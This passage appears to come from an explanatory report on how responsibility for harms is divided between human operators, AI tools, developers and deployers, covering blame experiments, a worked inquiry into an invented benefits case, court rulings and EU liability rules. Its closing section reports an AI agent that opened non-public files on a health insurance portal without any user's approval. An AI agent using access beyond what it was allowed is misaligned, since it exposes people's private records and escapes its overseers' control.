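In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and the plane's manufacturer, Airbus, of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because nobody could prove that their mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge in the appeal said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that the pilots were acting within. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026)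 adds that Airbus had known about problems with this type of tube since at least 2002. Both companies said they would appeal.

"Solely" is hard to accept as a claim about causes, since the official investigation found that pilot error contributed to the crash. An investigator determined not to make the operator a crumple zone can go too far and treat her as if she had played no part.

Elish finds no crumple zone in the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident. Soon after the Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, for example, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did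 not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off. The invented agency should therefore avoid naming a culprit in the first week.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Elish relies on a few famous accidents, which cannot show how common the bias is. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested for it in five studies, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In the first, 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, each either a person or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

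If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. If both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. A machine in the main role scored 57 with a human as second driver and 68 with another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. The seasonal worker's case resembles these crashes because the tool flagged her wrongly and the caseworker did not correct the error.

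Awad and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in all five studies, but its size varied widely, from about 11 points when people read realistic newspaper articles to under three in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They warn that juries may be too lenient with car manufacturers. The smallest gap is weak support for that warning, but the larger gaps in the other studies make it a reasonable worry.

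*The Double Standard of Ownership* cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Those studies compare a machine's accident with a person's, whereas the bias against operators appears when a person and a machine contribute to the same accident.

### Avery's "fumble bias"

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery examined how people assign fault when a machine hands a task to a person just before something goes wrong. Jury-eligible participants read about 16 accidents in which an AI had told the human driver to take over. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault. Other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that made it.

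In a second experiment, participants read about an AI that recommended bail of 40,000 dollars for a Black defendant when 5,000 would have been more usual. The judge followed the recommendation, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read a version in which a human expert made the recommendation.

| Who might be at fault | Participants | Average score (below 50 = operator more at fault) |
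|---|---|---|
| Driver or AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the company | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge or AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge or human expert | 65 | 46.8 |

The scores for the car accidents are extreme but hard to interpret, because no participant read about a human handing over the wheel for comparison. In some of the stories, the driver had also been in control for at least half an hour before the crash, so blaming the driver is not obviously a bias. The bail experiment is more convincing because both versions said the judge was ultimately responsible, yet people blamed the judge more when the advice came from an AI.

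Avery suspects that people look for the nearest party capable of doing wrong to blame. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100 and the judge's at 63, and they tended to put more of the blame on parties they rated higher.

The bias seems possible to correct. In a further study with 80 people, half also read about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a task. Their average score was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. But the text stated bluntly that handovers set people up to fail, and answers varied more among its readers, so it may have made some of them harsher. The agency's investigator could start by reading about automation bias and the tool's error rate, as long as she also looks at what this caseworker did.

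### Blaming oneself, the user or the victim

More recent experiments suggest that people also turn this bias on themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people about a bank team that made mistakes with loans. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being that person and had to take the responsibility themselves.

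The studies were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers did not publish their analysis plan beforehand, but all four gave the same result. In the first study, participants who worked with an AI did not hold themselves mainly at fault. They took 48 points themselves, slightly less than half, compared with only 41 when they worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues found that part of the difference came from seeing the AI as less free to choose. An investigator should therefore be careful with a caseworker's confession, which may reflect how she feels about working with software more than what she could have done.

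The participants could divide responsibility only between two team members and could not assign any to the bank or the AI's supplier. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* suggests that this limit matters, because adding the developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the human user and hardly changed their ratings of the AI. An inquiry that considers only the caseworker and the tool may judge the caseworker more harshly just because it leaves out other parties.

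An investigator who blames the tool can also create a problem, because the tool cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the system's user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

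At first, 36 per cent of the jurors assigned the system some fault in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the system, but their second answers were quite different.

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave the system's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
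| Juror who raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror who shifted blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should take over the system's whole share, some of the blame went to the wrong party in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the system, compared with only 27 per cent if it is acceptable to raise everyone's share in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues do not insist on either standard. But neither justifies the third juror's response, which was to more than double the victim's share after learning only that software cannot be at fault. The agency's investigator can avoid this by never leaving "the tool" as a conclusion. She should instead name the choice that made the tool go wrong and who made that choice.

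### The steps of an inquiry

The inquiry can go through four steps:

1. Reconstruct what each party could see and change at the time.
2. Test what would have happened if each had acted differently.
3. Compare what each did with the duties it had.
4. Decide separately who deserves blame, who should pay and who must repair the system.

Suppose the invented agency had assigned duties before launch and the seasonal worker lost her payment anyway. The investigator uses the decision record to rerun her claim, which the tool had scored at 81, above the threshold of 70. The inquiry might produce this table of invented results.

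| Party | What it could see | What it could change | Result of the test | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The old claims it used for training | The model and the screen | A model trained on more seasonal workers gives a score of 52, so no flag | Test the tool on groups the agency names; not done |
| Operations manager | The share of flags that were wrong | The threshold and staffing | A threshold of 78 still flags this claim but cuts the total from 600 to 400 | Set and review the threshold; not done |
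| Caseworker | The banner, and the payslips if she opened them | This suspension | Seven of ten other caseworkers also suspend the payment | Read the file and ring the claimant; not done |
| Claimant | Her own work and pay | Nothing, once she had declared her income | Without the July income, no flag | Declare her income; done |

In the first step, the investigator has to set aside what she has learned since. She knows the payslips explained everything, so the case may look obvious to her, but the caseworker saw a red banner and had other files waiting.

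The ten caseworkers in the table took what accident investigators call a substitution test. They work in another office and did not know what had happened. The investigator mixed this claim into an ordinary day's files and gave them the same screen and pace of work. If all ten had suspended the payment, replacing the caseworker would almost certainly not have helped. Three of them opened the payslips and cleared the claim, so she could have done so too, but the agency had given her a task at which most of her colleagues failed. The investigator then gave the file to ten others with the payslip total on the first page. Only one suspended the payment, which is strong evidence that the screen contributed to the mistake.

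The test also shows that the manager's neglect mattered indirectly. A higher threshold would still have flagged this claimant, but with only 400 flags a month, the caseworkers would have had time to read the file and ring her. The investigator could check this by repeating the substitution test at the slower pace.

Comparing each party's actions with its duties may move some responsibility back to the agency. If nobody at the agency mentioned seasonal workers, the designer did not break its duty to test the tool on the groups the agency named, although a careful designer might have asked about other groups. If the agency did name seasonal workers and the designer ignored the request to test for them, the designer is much more to blame.

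The last step lets the agency repay the claimant at once and settle later whether the designer owes the agency a contribution. Courts also separate blame from compensation. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that the court that acquitted the two companies in 2023 still acknowledged their civil liability. The designer has to retrain the model even if the inquiry decides that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

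### A degree of responsibility

The second step is to check whether changing one thing would have changed the outcome. This test gives odd results when several causes would each have been enough. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody was responsible for the result.

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern deal with this by measuring how far an action was from being decisive. They define its degree of responsibility as

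1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If the vote was 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes was already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If it was 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one vote became decisive. Then k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

In the invented case, the payment stopped because the tool flagged the claim, the caseworker suspended the payment and the manager did not cancel the suspension before the payment run. Changing any one of these would have prevented the harm, so the designer, the caseworker and the manager each have a degree of 1. So does the claimant, because the tool would not have flagged her claim if she hadn't earned anything in July. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares.

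Suppose the agency had required a majority vote of its three caseworkers, and all three had voted to suspend the payment without opening the payslips. One colleague would have to switch before the first caseworker's vote became decisive, so her degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, even though she was just as careless as before. An organisation could lower everybody's degree of responsibility by requiring more signatures, without making anyone read the file.

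The measure cannot determine blame, because it takes no account of what people knew or what their duties were. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what she believed before she acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

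A caseworker who knows that 320 of the 600 flags are wrong, and suspends a payment without reading the file, has a 53 per cent chance of causing a wrongful suspension, so her degree of blame is 0.53. If she thinks only one flag in 20 is wrong, it is 0.05. The agency could therefore cut her blame by more than 90 per cent by hiding the error rate from her. This may be fair to her if she had no way of finding out. But her score does not show that someone else hid the figure, and it would be equally low if the agency had emailed her the error rate and she had not read the message. The investigator still has to ask what she ought to have known, which depends on her duties.

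### Three cases in court

Courts have to divide liability even when the philosophical questions remain open. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned the deployer of a chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, passengers could not claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

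Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this argument remarkable and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should contribute. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply easily to an agency that tried to blame its tool.

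*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the designer can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his discrimination claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, the employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday's software.

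In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminated, and neither ruling decided the question. On this theory, whether a designer counts as an employer's agent depends largely on what the employer has handed over to the software. A designer whose software rejects applicants before any person sees them might be an agent, while one that sells a spreadsheet is unlikely to be.

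In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the fault between a driver and the maker of his car. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

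In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was roughly 43 million. It also awarded 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

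The jury assigned the driver the larger share of responsibility but still punished the company. The larger share fits the experiments by Awad and colleagues, but it is not evidence that this jury was biased, since McGee had looked away. The experiments may underestimate how harshly jurors judge a company after weeks of evidence about its choices.

### From percentages to money

Who pays depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages of fault a jury assigns. Nguyen and colleagues explain the main American rules. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover everything she is owed from any defendant at fault, which helps her if another defendant has no money. If the victim is partly at fault, most states reduce her compensation, and some refuse it altogether.

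In the case of the leaked manuscript, the third juror raised the victim's share of the responsibility from 10 to 25 per cent. Where compensation falls in proportion to the victim's fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $15,000 less. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full amount she is owed from a company if the user cannot pay, but she would not recover the money she lost because jurors blamed her.

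An employer may also gain little by blaming its staff. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the shares together because the employer was liable for the employee's fault. The total of 64 per cent was above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability, so the employer could have to pay the whole award. If similar rules applied to the invented agency, moving fault from the manager to the caseworker would not change what the agency owed.

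Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, courts hearing certain discrimination cases divide fault between developers and deployers. Because a court has to decide how much each contributed, both companies have a reason to keep good records.

### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to clearly cover software, including AI systems. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as strict liability for AI products, which means a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

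This can be very hard with a complicated model. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise from updates or continued learning under its control. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by pointing out that a third party, such as a careless operator, contributed to the harm, so it gains less by shifting blame to the operator.

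The directive would probably not help the seasonal worker much. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit payment. Even if she became clinically depressed after losing her flat, she would have to show that a defect in the tool caused her depression. A version of the tool that went on sale before the deadline would fall under the old rules.

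The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with losses the product rules leave out. It was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A claimant who wants compensation from an agency for a careless decision therefore still depends mostly on national law, which varies by country.

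### An act that no user approved

In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user had approved this, so no one close to the act, such as a caseworker or driver, could take the blame, and the inquiry turned to the developer.

The same steps apply to a case like this, but the important choices come earlier. An investigator would ask who gave the agent its task and internet access, what limits they set, and whether anyone was monitoring it and could have stopped it. She could then rerun the task in a closed copy of the portal, once with narrower permissions and once with a rule that a person must approve any attempt to open restricted files. If either change prevents the act, whoever could have made that change has to explain why they did not.

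The organization that runs a portal also has a duty to protect its files, so an inquiry should check whether they were properly secured. Weak security would be a second cause, but it would not excuse a developer that had let its agent try to access files without permission. Whatever the inquiry finds, people whose records an agent has opened should hear about it promptly.
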